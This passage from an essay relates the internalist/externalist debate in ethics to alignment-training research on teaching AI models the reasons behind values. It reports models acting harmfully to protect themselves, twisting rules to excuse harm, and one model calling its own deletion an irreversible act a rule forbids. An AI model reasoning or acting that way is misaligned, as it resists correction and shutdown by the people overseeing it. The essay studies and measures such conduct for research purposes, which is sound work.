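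In their most surprising data, a user asked for advice about a dilemma, such as whether to get round a rule to achieve something worthwhile, and the AI, which faced no temptation itself, gave a careful answer. Training on 3 million tokens of this advice lowered the rate to about 1%, as low as with 85 million tokens of the similar scenarios. The model also did better on a broader assessment of its conduct. When the researchers left out the last step in preparing the advice, in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution better, the rate was 19%. So training on discussions of dilemmas did very little by itself, and most of the improvement came from the quality of the answers.

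This result bears on the dispute between internalists and externalists because the model practised judging what other people should do, and its own conduct improved. Smith would expect that of a rational person whose moral judgement had improved. But the better replies differed in more than their reasons. To produce the replies about temptations, the researchers had prompted the AI to be open about its uncertainty, to oppose deception and to leave final decisions to humans. A model could have learned from them to play a scrupulous, deferential character, as the models trained on insecure code may have learned to play a villain. Kutasov and colleagues got a similar improvement from fictional stories about well-behaved AIs, which fits this explanation at least as well.

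### Cream cheese and Brie

Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, isolated the effect of reasons more cleanly. They trained one copy of a small Llama model on documents explaining that an AI likes certain cheeses because they are affordable, and another copy on documents explaining that it likes them because they are American. They then trained both copies on the same conversations, in which an AI preferred those cheeses to others, for instance cream cheese to Brie. Afterwards the first copy also preferred cheaper things in art and transport, and the second took more pro-American positions on politics.

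So models trained on the same examples can generalize differently depending on the reason they learn for them. This resembles one of the abilities Hills describes, drawing a similar conclusion from a similar reason. But the models adopted whichever reason they had read. Someone who understands a value should also be able to tell when a proposed reason is bad, and the experiment did not require this.

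Li and colleagues then used documents explaining why an AI shouldn't do harm to protect itself. Training on these documents and examples of good behaviour reduced one Qwen model's rate of harmful conduct from 68% to 5% and another's from 54% to 7%. Training on examples with written reasoning, but without the documents, left the rates at 48% and 14%. With many more examples, however, training without the documents matched the first method on the second model.

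The researchers also compared three versions of the same five rules: the bare rules, the rules with explanations, and the rules with many detailed sub-rules. Explanations and sub-rules both improved conduct, but explanations did more to stop models from twisting a rule to excuse harm. In one model, the rate of such twisting fell from 20% to 2% with explanations and to 12% with sub-rules. The Decoder's *AI models follow their values better when they first learn why* describes a model that called its own deletion the kind of irreversible action a rule was meant to prevent. A model that knew the rule's purpose would find it harder to misuse the rule this way. The Decoder also mentions that nobody has tested the method against strong pressure from reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for results.

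*Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning* (2026) takes the idea further by training models to reason about whatever principles they are given. Judges compared the trained models' replies with those of models that had only received the principles as instructions. On principles that were not in the training, they preferred the trained models' replies in 82.5–94.7% of comparisons. The advantage extended to medical and financial principles. This is evidence that a model can learn to apply unfamiliar principles, but a model that will follow any set of principles may understand many values without being committed to any of them.

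### What better transfer would show

When training on reasons improves conduct in situations unlike the training data, the model can't have relied on a stored list of approved acts. It might still have learned general caution rather than an understanding of the value. To test this, researchers could adapt the cheese experiment to honesty by training two models on the same honest replies to hotel guests, but with different reasons. One would learn that lies take away people's power to decide for themselves, and the other that guests who catch you lying don't come back.

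The models should then differ in how they treat a guest who is leaving the country for good and will never find out if he is deceived, because only the first has a reason to be honest with him. Both should also differ from a merely cautious model, which might refuse to help a guest keep her husband's surprise party secret. A third model would train on the same honest replies and explanations, shuffled so that no explanation fitted its reply. If that model behaved just as well in the new cases, the moral tone of the text would have been enough to produce the improvement, which would then be little evidence of whether the models had grasped the reasons.

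Suppose the first model passes by being honest with the departing guest even when the hotel offers it a reward for filling rooms. That would be good evidence that the reason it learned guides what it does. Externalists could say that training taught the model to understand honesty and, separately, to care about it. Internalists could say that it came to care about honesty in coming to understand it. Removing the reward and then offering a larger one for lying would show how strongly the reason influences the model, but probably wouldn't settle which side is right.
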